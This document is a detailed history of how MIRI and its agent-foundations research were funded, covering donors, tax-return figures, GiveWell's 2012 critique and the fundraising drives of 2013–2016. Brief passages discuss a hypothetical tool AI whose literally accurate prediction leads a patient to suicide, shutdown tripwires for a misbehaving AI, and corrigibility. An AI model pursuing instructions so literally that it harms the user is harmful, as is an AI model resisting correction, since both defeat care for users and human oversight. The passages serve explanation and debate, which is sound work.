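# How MIRI and Foundational Alignment Research Were Funded

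## What MIRI did and where its money came from, in outline

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research charity in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. From 2013 it was the main center for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its own reasoning. Its researchers hoped this work would make advanced AI safe. Private donors paid for nearly all of the work, and most of the money came from a few people who had made fortunes in software and cryptocurrency, or from grantmakers who spend such fortunes.

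Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the charity in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They first meant to build a self-improving AI as fast as they could, assuming that a smarter mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making such an AI safe. Between 2006 and 2012 it mostly built an audience, through a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit and the web forum LessWrong. It then sold the conference, took its present name in January 2013 and announced that April that it would do less outreach and more mathematics, as Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. In 2017 it moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research, most of which it kept private, and by the end of 2020 it had largely abandoned that work. It has put communications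 and policy first since 2023, and its agent foundations team left in 2024.

### Agent foundations through one example

The definition of pi settles whether its digit at decimal place 10^100 is a 7, but nobody has the computing power to find out. A sensible person asked to bet would put the chance at one in ten. The ordinary rules of probability don't allow that answer. They give logically equivalent statements the same probability, and every theorem of arithmetic is equivalent, given the axioms, to a triviality such as 1 = 1. A reasoner who follows the rules must therefore assign probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement the axioms refute, before doing any calculation. Only a reasoner with unlimited time could do this. An AI system faces the same problem when it has to predict what its own code, or a successor's, will do. The answer follows from facts it has, but it has no time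 to derive it.

In September 2016 MIRI announced a paper on this problem, "Logical Induction", by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues. The paper treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. A reasoner might set a price of 50 cents on each of a long series of distant digits being a 7, with slow computation settling the contracts later. A trader who sold all of them would collect 50 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining an average of 40 cents a contract for as long as this continued.

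"Logical Induction" proposes a criterion for good reasoning under which no trader of this sort can exist. No betting rule that a computer can carry out in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) may win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. A reasoner that meets the criterion must lower its price towards 10 cents if no quick rule predicts the digits. The paper also gives an algorithm that provably meets the criterion but is far too slow for practical use. An outside expert's praise for the paper later became one of the stated reasons for a multi-million-dollar grant.

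### Why science agencies did not pay

Research like this is cheap because salaries are almost its only expense. In early 2011 the institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that it paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year and that its whole programme of live-in fellows cost about $15,000 a month. A government science agency could easily have covered these sums, but none appears among the contributors of $5,000 or more whom MIRI names.

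The reasons have to be inferred. Agencies mostly fund people with university posts, and they rely on panels of specialists in an established field to rank proposals. MIRI was not part of a university, and agent foundations had no departments or journals of its own from which to draw a panel. The case for the work also depended on a forecast about future AI that few academics then shared. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015, identified a conference in January of that year as the turning point, when leading academics began to pay attention to the risk. MIRI's announcement in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research private by default cannot have helped, because it left reviewers little to judge.

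This explanation is only partial. Philosophers of probability had discussed the pi problem since the 1960s, and a logician with a university chair could have sought a grant for it as ordinary theory. But no agency was likely to fund a whole institute organised around the forecast.

### The terms that funders use

General support, which a charity may spend on anything within its mission, let MIRI move from mathematics to engineering and then to policy without asking its donors for permission. A restricted gift carries conditions on purpose or timing. The largest gift in MIRI's history, from an anonymous donor in 2021, allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million a year through 2024 and the remainder from 2025. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025) show that the balance under time restrictions fell by the full $2.5 million in 2024, from $8.59 million to $6.09 million.

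A charity's runway is how long its reserves, the money it holds unspent, would last at its current rate of spending with no income. MIRI ended 2025 with net assets of $12.37 million and spent $7.66 million that year, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, which its auditors signed in July 2026. Dividing net assets by annual spending gives a runway of 1.6 years, or about 19 months.

Reserves also affect room for more funding, the amount of extra money an organisation could use well. A charity with years of spending in reserve and nobody suitable to hire has little room for more funding, however good its work. Small donors often look for matching, in which a larger donor promises to add a fixed amount for each dollar others give, up to a limit. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations to the institute in the winter of 2005–06, up to $100,000.

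MIRI has been the fiscal sponsor of AI Impacts, a small group that studies the likely course of AI and surveys researchers about it. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and holds money for a project that is not itself a charity. At the end of 2023, MIRI held $416,870 that only AI Impacts could use.

### Income and spending by year

US charities report their finances each year on a tax return called Form 990. The figures below for 2010 to 2024 come from MIRI's returns, as digitised in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the 2025 row comes from the audited accounts. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

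| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Largest known source in the bigger or more unusual years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.44 | |
| 2011 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 | |
| 2012 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 0.75 | |
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.78 | |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.19 | Jed McCaleb, 0.5 in the cryptocurrency XRP |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.26 | |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.10 | Open Philanthropy, 0.5 |
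| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.65 | Open Philanthropy or an anonymous Ethereum investor |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.91 | Probably a second anonymous Ethereum investor |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 | Open Philanthropy, from a two-year grant of 7.70 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 | The anonymous investor of 2018, 15.59 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 | |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 | |
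| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 | Gifts (0.60) fell short of interest and dividends (0.62) |
| 2025 | 4.58 | 7.66 | 12.37 | Investment returns, 1.79 |

Two entries in the last column are estimates. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant paid $1.25 million a year, and the anonymous investor seems to have given a similar amount that year. Contributions in 2018 came to $5.52 million. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's instalment and the $0.95 million that MIRI raised in its year-end drive leaves about $3.3 million, and a large part of that most likely came from the anonymous investor.

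The audited accounts show higher income than the tax returns, $2.97 million against $1.86 million in 2023 and $2.07 million against $1.53 million in 2024. The audited figures include gains on investments MIRI has not yet sold and, in 2023, $224,584 of donated office space. Calculated as on the tax returns, 2025 income would be closer to $4.3 million.

Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011) is the best guide to the years before 2010. Reinhart, a prospective donor, went through the institute's tax returns from 2002 on. The institute had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, but when Reinhart wrote, it did not have enough to cover a year's costs.

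From 2013 to 2016, when MIRI worked mainly on mathematics, it spent $5.1 million, less than it spent in 2019 alone. The $5.1 million paid for the work that produced "Logical Induction". MIRI received much larger sums later, as it was moving on to other kinds of research. It received 39 per cent of its 2010 to 2024 income in 2021 and has relied on that money since. From 2022 to 2024 it took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million.

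MIRI's spending also shifted from research to outreach. It spent $3.25 million on research and $1.76 million on outreach in 2024, then $1.76 million on research and $3.80 million on outreach in 2025. Even the 2024 research figure is a poor measure of spending on mathematics, because MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes that research programme as technical work in support of AI governance.

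### The largest contributors

By 30 April 2026 MIRI had had 4,813 contributors. These are the ones with totals of $750,000 or more in MIRI's *Top Contributors*:

| Contributor | Listed total | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Grantmaker advising Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures; now named Coefficient Giving |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |
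| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $3,372,000 | Grant programme funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | A developer of Skype |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Peter Thiel's foundation |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1,101,000 | Charity that passed on grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $788,994 | Fund of pooled donations, part of EA Funds |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | Developer of the Ripple and Stellar currency systems |
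| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | Developer of the x264 video software |

The largest donor is not named, because MIRI names only people who wish to be recognised. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous Ethereum investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, above Open Philanthropy. The list gives no amounts, but the donors whose totals are known appear in order of how much they gave. If the whole list follows this order, the Ethereum investor has given more than $15.9 million. By the same reasoning, the anonymous investor who gave in 2017 gave between $1.1 million and $1.6 million, and another who gave in 2026 gave between $1.6 million and $5.4 million.

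SFF mostly distributes Tallinn's money, so their two totals are better combined, at about $5.0 million. MIRI's totals for named donors also include the matching funds their gifts brought in, so a person's total can be higher than what that person paid.

Some of the money MIRI received was not for its own work. In 2024 it recorded $422,338 in grants, of which $310,000 was restricted. The restricted money went into the AI Impacts fund. MIRI released about $561,000 from that fund during the year, but the balance fell by only $250,000, so roughly $310,000 of new money must have been added. Nearly three quarters of that year's grants were therefore for another group.

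MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed Open Philanthropy's total as $14,758,050 in November 2021. By April 2026 the total had risen by $1,167,093, although Open Philanthropy made its last large grant to MIRI in 2020. Grants for AI Impacts may explain the increase. Open Philanthropy had funded that group before, with $32,000 in December 2016, but no dated grant links the increase to AI Impacts, and the cause remains unknown. The 2021 total was itself about $0.7 million more than the four main grants to MIRI, made in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. Those grants add up to $14.07 million, which is the safer figure for what Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI itself.

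## The first donors and GiveWell's refusal, 2000–2012

Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs, gave the money to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000. How much they gave is unclear. Their gift must have covered most of the first nine months, because the institute began accepting donations only in April 2001, after it obtained tax-exempt status. Its main products over the next two years were Yudkowsky's long essays on building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit what people want, and a programming language called Flare, which it cancelled in 2003.

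That year Yudkowsky wrote to supporters that the institute needed an executive director and some exceptionally bright programmers. Tyler Emerson became director in March 2004, and the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. According to Timelines, the institute won Peter Thiel as a donor while Emerson was director.

### Thiel, Tallinn and the matching drives

By February 2006, donors had given enough to claim all of Thiel's first $100,000 match. Their gifts and the match together brought the institute at least $200,000, about six times what it had held at the end of 2004. Thiel joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University that May.

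A $400,000 match in 2007, which Thiel partly backed, did less well. One supporter later remembered on LessWrong that the drive had not reached half its target by the deadline, and guessed that this had made Thiel less generous afterwards. Another supporter there put the total at about $270,000. Both could be right if that figure includes the matching money, since donors would then have given only about $135,000.

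Thiel was still the largest supporter in 2010. In February 2011, staff estimated for GiveWell that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Their total was too low. The 2010 tax return shows $0.91 million of income, which makes Thiel's share a little over a quarter. The Thiel Foundation kept giving until about 2015. Timelines doesn't record why it stopped.

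Staff told GiveWell that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, a longtime donor who ran a mobile software startup called Quinly, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations for a month. More drives followed in 2011 and in the winter of 2012. About 20 regular donors provided the matching money for one of the 2011 drives, which was also for $125,000.

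A sceptical reader asked what those 20 people would do with the money if nobody matched it. If they would give it to the institute anyway, the match added nothing. One of them, who had pledged $1,100, planned to pay only the fraction that the drive earned and spend the rest on a party.

Tax law gave the institute a better reason to want small gifts. An American public charity must show that enough of its support comes from the public, and one person's gifts count towards this only up to 2 per cent of the charity's total support over several years. A charity that received $2 million over the period could count only $40,000 from a patron who had given half the money. Public support must make up at least 10 per cent of the total, and preferably a third. During the 2011 drive, the institute told supporters that it was running short of public support. Each small donation therefore made it easier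 to accept large ones from people like Thiel.

### What the money bought

The February 2011 interview gives the clearest account of how the institute spent its income. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, asked the questions, and Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, gave most of the answers. The institute spent roughly $500,000 a year, including about $226,000 on four full-time employees, and most of the rest went on the fellows.

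Yudkowsky was turning a series of LessWrong essays on rationality into two books. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic publications. Some fellows were thinking about why there is no sign of alien civilisations. Others were revising updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows whatever plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation.

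That last project was an early piece of agent foundations. So was one of the institute's main questions, according to Murray: how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its goal. Yudkowsky had also spent a year on Friendly AI research with Marcello Herreshoff. But this was a small part of the institute's work, and it held its first workshop on mathematical logic and probability only in November 2012. The institute spent $2.9 million from 2010 to 2012, more than half of what it would spend over the next four years, when it focused on mathematics.

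Some of the early money had gone towards building general AI. From 2008 the institute supported OpenCog, an open-source project led by Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research until 2010.

The writing and events did bring in donors. Murray said the fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations. Yudkowsky began publishing a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction in 2010, and Timelines notes that several of the larger later donors first heard of the institute through it. The Singularity Summit made a small profit, and in 2010 it drew more than 600 people.

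Singularity University, a separate organisation that runs courses on new technology, announced in December 2012 that it had bought the Summit. The Summit made so little profit that the institute gave up little income by selling it. The institute may have lost more in new contacts, but its staff no longer had to run a yearly conference that had little to do with the mathematics of safe AI.

### The theft of 2009

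Amy Willey Labenz started as an intern in September 2009 and within about two months discovered that someone was stealing from the institute. The loss came to $118,803, or 19 per cent of that year's receipts. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer in December and made her chief operating officer the following April.

The institute's tax filing blamed a contractor, while Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, later wrote of two former employees. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he reported that the institute had won judgments that year ordering both to repay everything, and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts so there were fewer to watch, and at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked them.

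The board reported the theft even though it knew that doing so would cost it donations. Someone who took part in its discussion explained why in the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. The board did not want secrets that others could expose, and it felt it owed donors honesty. It had also learned that people who embezzle from charities often steal from several before one goes to the police.

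In the same discussion, a reader said that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit. The institute had no such audit, and Muehlhauser answered that its books were not yet in good enough order for an accountant to sign. He said that fixing them would cost money and that donors could earmark gifts for this.

### GiveWell's doubts, 2010–2011

In its early years GiveWell mostly recommended charities that help poor people in developing countries, but readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky gave a first answer in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He thought AI carried enormous risks and that too many people laughed them off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

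Karnofsky explained his reasons in the comments. Some supporters argued that human extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of preventing it justified a gift. Karnofsky compared this to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward. You can't prove that the chance of the reward is zero, so if you decide by multiplying that chance by the size of the reward, you hand over the wallet. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he complained that nobody had given him any basis for one.

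Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that voting is sensible even though one vote has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. He thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With seven billion people alive, that equals seven lives saved in expectation. This is a modest return on a lifetime of giving unless future generations also count, and Beckstead thought they did. Karnofsky answered that he was not comfortable putting the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low.

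In the 2011 interview, Murray said the institute had no immediate plans to do much more if it received much more money. He said a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the groundwork and the team did not exist yet. Louie Helm, who joined the staff later that year, complained that Karnofsky had talked to someone who did not know the institute's plans. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that both Vassar and Willey Labenz had corrected the notes before he published them.

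Tallinn gave a similar account in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a phone call and weeks of emails that the two men published. He said the institute seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing, and admitted he knew little about its research. He gave because it had been the first group to point out the problem to him, and because he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal illness, where even a badly timed search for a cure is better than none. He wanted the institute to build practical tools, such as hidden tripwires that would shut down a misbehaving AI.

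Karnofsky thought the effort was too early, and compared it to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He doubted that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were precise enough to apply to whatever researchers eventually built.

By January 2012 the institute's representatives were telling Karnofsky that they could use more money after all. He wrote under the 2010 post that they had shown no interest in explaining how they would use it.

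### "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute"

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published his full case on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. GiveWell had by then started GiveWell Labs, which could recommend a charity in any field, so he could no longer say that the institute was outside GiveWell's scope. Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna were among those who read his draft. Tuna's foundation later became one of the institute's largest donors. By the time it made its first grant to the institute in 2016, Karnofsky had changed his mind on some of these points.

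Karnofsky began with the research. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent even if the institute designed an AI, proved that its goals were Friendly, and had a hundred of the best-qualified people check the proof before switching it on. The proof might contain a mistake or rest on a wrong definition of safety, as still happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The AI might also have the right goals but a wrong picture of the world. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that this plan allowed no tests.

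He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the result. Since most software works as a tool, Karnofsky expected that very capable AI could too, and that people could then use it to study safety far better than the institute could in 2012. Partly for this reason, he thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that the institute's theory would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it had would be harmful because it encouraged people to build agents.

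Karnofsky's second set of objections concerned the organisation and did not depend on the first. The organisation wanted to develop a theory of Friendly AI, but its staff spent most of their time on other things and published little. It had few impressive endorsements. Thiel gave money, but judging by his talks at the Summit, he favoured faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements that supported this. The theft had equalled 22 per cent of the 2009 budget, and he had found no satisfactory public explanation of it.

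He advised donors to withhold their money. Those who cared about extinction risk could put it into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets donors recommend grants later. This would show that money was waiting for a group that could earn it. He did not want the institute to close, and he acknowledged that the case for giving it some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had at the time.

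### The replies

Muehlhauser had seen a draft of the post, and Karnofsky printed Muehlhauser's response at the top. In it, Muehlhauser wrote that most of the complaints were either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing.

He was blunter in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute had lacked a donor database, a strategic plan and proper tracking of expenses, all of which he had found covered in a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he became director and phoned its advisers, most of them said that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never been able to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed to either.

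Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky conceded little about the research. Yudkowsky, who addressed the question of tools, argued that "just show me a plan" is simple to say in English but hard to turn into a program. A program that could out-think people would have to choose among plans too complicated for anyone to check, and choose how to describe them. He used a reader's example in which a patient asks such a program for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. It replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The program was not malicious. Its designers had told it to give accurate predictions, and the prediction came true. Preventing such failures would take the same expertise as making an agent safe, so in Yudkowsky's view the institute was trying to recruit the right people whether the aim was a tool or an agent.

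Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so someone would build an agent even if the first six teams were careful. Karnofsky had expected this argument. He thought a team reckless enough to race ahead would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security. The institute's defenders made the stronger case on whether tools are automatically safe. They did much less to show that the institute's staff were the right experts, or that mathematics done in 2012 would still apply when such systems arrived.

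Muehlhauser explained that the institute had done little research because it had to build an audience first. He thought a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and until very recently the institute had had neither. This is a fair account of what the institute did, but it put donors in an awkward position, because the institute needed their money before it could do the research and Karnofsky wanted to see achievements before anyone gave. The institute's income in 2012 was $1.63 million, still less than Muehlhauser thought a team required.

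He also objected to the donor-advised fund, because the charity that holds such a fund is not legally bound to follow the donor's wishes. He thought it cheaper to reform the institute than to start a new organisation, which would need years to gain the experience and supporters the institute already had, but reform still cost money. Karnofsky was not persuaded. He replied that donors have little by which to measure an organisation with such a broad mission, so they need more confidence in its staff, and that it should hold up against charities in every field.

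### What changed afterwards

Karnofsky had hoped that, if he was right, the institute would improve or its supporters would leave. It did improve, but neither Muehlhauser nor Yudkowsky credited the post with a particular reform in their replies. Muehlhauser said he had been working on the problems before it appeared, and the dates support him. The changes to the bank accounts began under Willey Labenz, and Muehlhauser and Helm joined the staff in September 2011. The post clearly did lead the institute to send Karnofsky just under 14,000 words of official response, well within the 50,000-word limit he had promised to read.

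Karnofsky's complaint about goals and activities may have hastened the turn to mathematics, but it probably did not cause it. Muehlhauser's reply of July 2012 had already described a research team as the aim of all the earlier outreach. The first workshop came six months after Karnofsky's post, the sale of the Summit followed within weeks, and the new strategy came the next April. By October 2013, when Karnofsky questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in the exchange recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the staff were organising workshops and Paul Christiano was extending a result from the first one.

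Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much the reforms owed to donors. Yudkowsky said the institute had survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because money kept coming in, and that it could afford to keep paying him long before anyone knew he would become director. If so, the donations Karnofsky thought unwise had paid for the new leadership he praised. Muehlhauser thought many of the improvements had not required more money, since they cost little and the institute could have made them years earlier.

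Supporters did not leave in any number that shows in the accounts. Income rose by about 70 per cent in 2012.

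## The yearly fundraising drives, 2013–2019

MIRI asked the public for money twice a year until 2015 and once a year after that. For each drive it set a deadline and usually a target, listed what it had done since the last drive, and described what it would do with more money. Until the winter of 2014–15, large donors offered matching money. MIRI then stopped offering its own match and published a separate plan for each of several funding levels.

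Most of the larger donors already knew Yudkowsky's writing. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in the past year how they had discovered the organization, and about 35 people answered. Twenty-one had discovered MIRI through his blog posts and four through his Harry Potter story, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Nearly all the respondents gave because they thought the mission was highly important, and about half also mentioned the new mathematical research. MIRI found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent time around these ideas.

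The amounts below for 2013 and 2014 include matching money. The table leaves out 2017, when a drive raised about $2.5 million, partly from cryptocurrency gifts.

| Drive | Target | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $400,000, half of it matching | $400,000 | Dozens |
| Winter 2013–14 | $250,000 of matching money | $333,000 to $400,000 (estimate) | – |
| Summer 2014 | $400,000, half of it matching | Just over $400,000 | 116 |
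| Winter 2014–15 | $200,000, half of it matching | About $200,000 | 83 |
| Summer 2015 | Five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 |
| Winter 2015 | Four, from $150,000 to $6 million | $351,298 | 175 |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 |
| Winter 2018 | Based on the next year's ordinary budget | $951,817 | 348 |
| Winter 2019 | – | $601,120 | More than 259 |

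### Matching gifts, 2013 and 2014

Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev provided the $200,000 in matching funds announced in MIRI's *2013 summer matching challenge* (2013). According to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013), MIRI posted on Facebook at 8.45 on the last evening that it was $555 short of its goal, and Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later.

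That winter Thiel offered up to $250,000 in matching funds. He would add $1 for each dollar from most donors, but $3 for each dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave at least that much. MIRI doubted that it could claim the full amount without new large donors. Ten gave, and the drive finished three weeks early, according to MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013). Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who joined the research staff in March 2015, made the final gift.

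Under the matching terms, donors to that drive gave between $83,000 and $150,000. The lower figure assumes that every gift earned the higher rate. The upper figure follows from the ten new large donors, who gave at least $50,000 between them and so earned at least $150,000 from Thiel. The others can have given at most $100,000 to claim the rest of his match.

A reader had asked in 2011 whether matching adds anything if the large donors would have given anyway. Thiel's terms for the next winter are a partial answer. He pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if other people gave the same amount, according to MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014). The best example of new money was from SV Gives, a one-day event for Silicon Valley charities. It brought in about $175,000, including about $63,000 in prizes and matching money from people who would not normally have supported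 MIRI, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015).

Jed McCaleb's gift of about $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP was larger than any of these drives. Muehlhauser wrote that it let the research grow sooner than he had planned. Timelines dates the gift to about January 2014, but MIRI's reviews put it in 2013, which better fits the jump in net assets that year.

Muehlhauser hoped to raise $1.7 million in 2014, but MIRI raised $1.24 million because he decided early on to put recruiting ahead of fundraising. Recruiting also fell short of his goals, which he blamed mostly on having too few staff to organise it. MIRI spent less than it took in that year, which supports his explanation, and more money would probably not have produced much more mathematics.

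### Five targets in the summer of 2015

Soares became executive director in June 2015, when interest in the field was rising quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, the year before. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with risks from new technology, had held the January conference that Soares called a turning point. MIRI wanted to hire faster but did not know how much its donors would pay for, so it let them decide by publishing five targets for a six-week drive, with a plan for each (MIRI, 2015).

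| Money raised | Size of research team | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Five, including two people about to start | Current work for about a year |
| $250,000 | Six to eight | Hire the best people from the summer's workshops |
| $500,000 | About ten | One or two type theorists; visiting professors |
| $1.5 million | As many as MIRI could absorb | Someone to recruit leading mathematicians; better job offers |
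| $3 million | No figure | Conferences, equipment, programming contests; a longer runway |
| $6 million | Several separate teams | Approaches other than agent foundations |

The drive had no donation matching. Soares (2015) told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that donors who would normally have provided a match gave directly to the drive instead. The drive's targets came with plans for what the money would buy, and one reader replied that the targets made it easier to think about what a donation would achieve.

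Type theory underlies certain programming languages in which a computer can check a proof by checking that a program has the right type, a description of the data it takes and returns. MIRI wanted to use one of these languages to write programs that could read and check other programs in the same language. Its researchers could then use working code to study how a system might come to trust another system like itself, a question they had until then worked on with equations on whiteboards. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) argued that the tools would also help people who build highly secure operating systems.

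The drive raised $631,957, over $200,000 more than any earlier drive, and passed two of the five targets. Many more people than usual gave between $5,000 and $50,000.

### How much of the plan MIRI carried out

On the last day of the drive, MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) named three new researchers. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, started the next day. Scott Garrabrant was to join after finishing his doctorate. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, was due to start in the autumn but postponed until 2016.

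MIRI ended 2015 with six full-time researchers. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) described this as doubling the team from three. But MIRI had said before the drive that it could already afford five. Garrabrant was the only full-time researcher it added that year beyond those five, although passing the $500,000 target was supposed to lead to about ten. In autumn 2016 it still had only seven research staff, with Bárász and one other person signed up to join.

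The rest of the plan also changed. By mid-2016 MIRI had not hired a type theorist, and an intern was doing the work. Instead of paying a few professors for the summer, it held a three-week series of talks and workshops for more than fifty researchers. Speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. MIRI also began paying its research associates, who had mostly been unpaid collaborators at other institutions, to work as part-time researchers. Malo Bourgon said the summer drive had made this possible.

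Donors gave far less than the $6 million MIRI wanted for a second approach to the problem, but MIRI still started one in July 2016. This was a programme on machine learning, the method behind most modern AI. MIRI largely set it aside a year later, after LaVictoire and another researcher, Jessica Taylor, had left. In this case, MIRI's plans depended more on which researchers were available than on which fundraising target it had reached.

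Garrabrant's appointment still mattered a great deal. In 2015 MIRI's researchers worked on two requirements for the probabilities assigned to unproved statements. The probabilities should respect logic, so if a program can output 3 or 7 but not both, the chances of the two outcomes must add up to at most 1. They should also follow observed patterns, such as the even spread of pi's digits. The team found a method for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible. "Logical Induction", with Garrabrant as first author, gave a single method that met both requirements.

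Garrabrant had come through MIRI's summer fellows programme, and the $250,000 target was for hiring people from that programme. This is the best evidence that small and medium donors influenced the mathematics, but it isn't conclusive, because MIRI already had about a year of runway and might have found the money for one more salary anyway.

MIRI was less pleased with its work on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that does not resist when people try to correct it. MIRI had expected modest progress but made little. Malo Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty.

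### What a larger team cost

In December MIRI planned to spend $1.825 million over the following year: $700,000 on existing researchers and contractors, $150,000 on new researchers, $475,000 on administrative staff, $250,000 on rent and other running costs, and $250,000 on events. MIRI (2015) pointed out that the running costs would not grow much as it hired more researchers, so each additional researcher would cost much less than the average cost per researcher.

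MIRI reported in *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) that the winter drive raised $351,298, but later revised the figure to $328,148. Even after its best year of drives, MIRI would need to take in close to $2 million a year by the middle of 2017 to keep about ten researchers. It had averaged $1 million a year over the previous five years.

Thiel stopped giving in 2015. He had given $250,000 in 2014, about a fifth of that year's contributions, but total contributions rose by 28 per cent in 2015 to $1.58 million. An anonymous donor gave $219,000. At least $137,000 came through Raising for Effective Giving, which collects donations mainly from poker players, and its parent foundation. Much of the remaining growth came from FLI.

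### The Future of Life Institute grants

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 to pass on to AI safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. MIRI had begun applying to grantmakers in late 2013 and had received nothing by April 2014. Its grant from FLI was its first real success with a grant programme.

MIRI administered three of the grants and took part in a fourth. The largest was $250,000 over three years for agent foundations. Another gave AI Impacts $49,310. The third paid Ramana Kumar $36,750 to work with MIRI's Benya Fallenstein on self-reference in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had already used the same prover to build a chain of reasoning systems in which each could trust the next.

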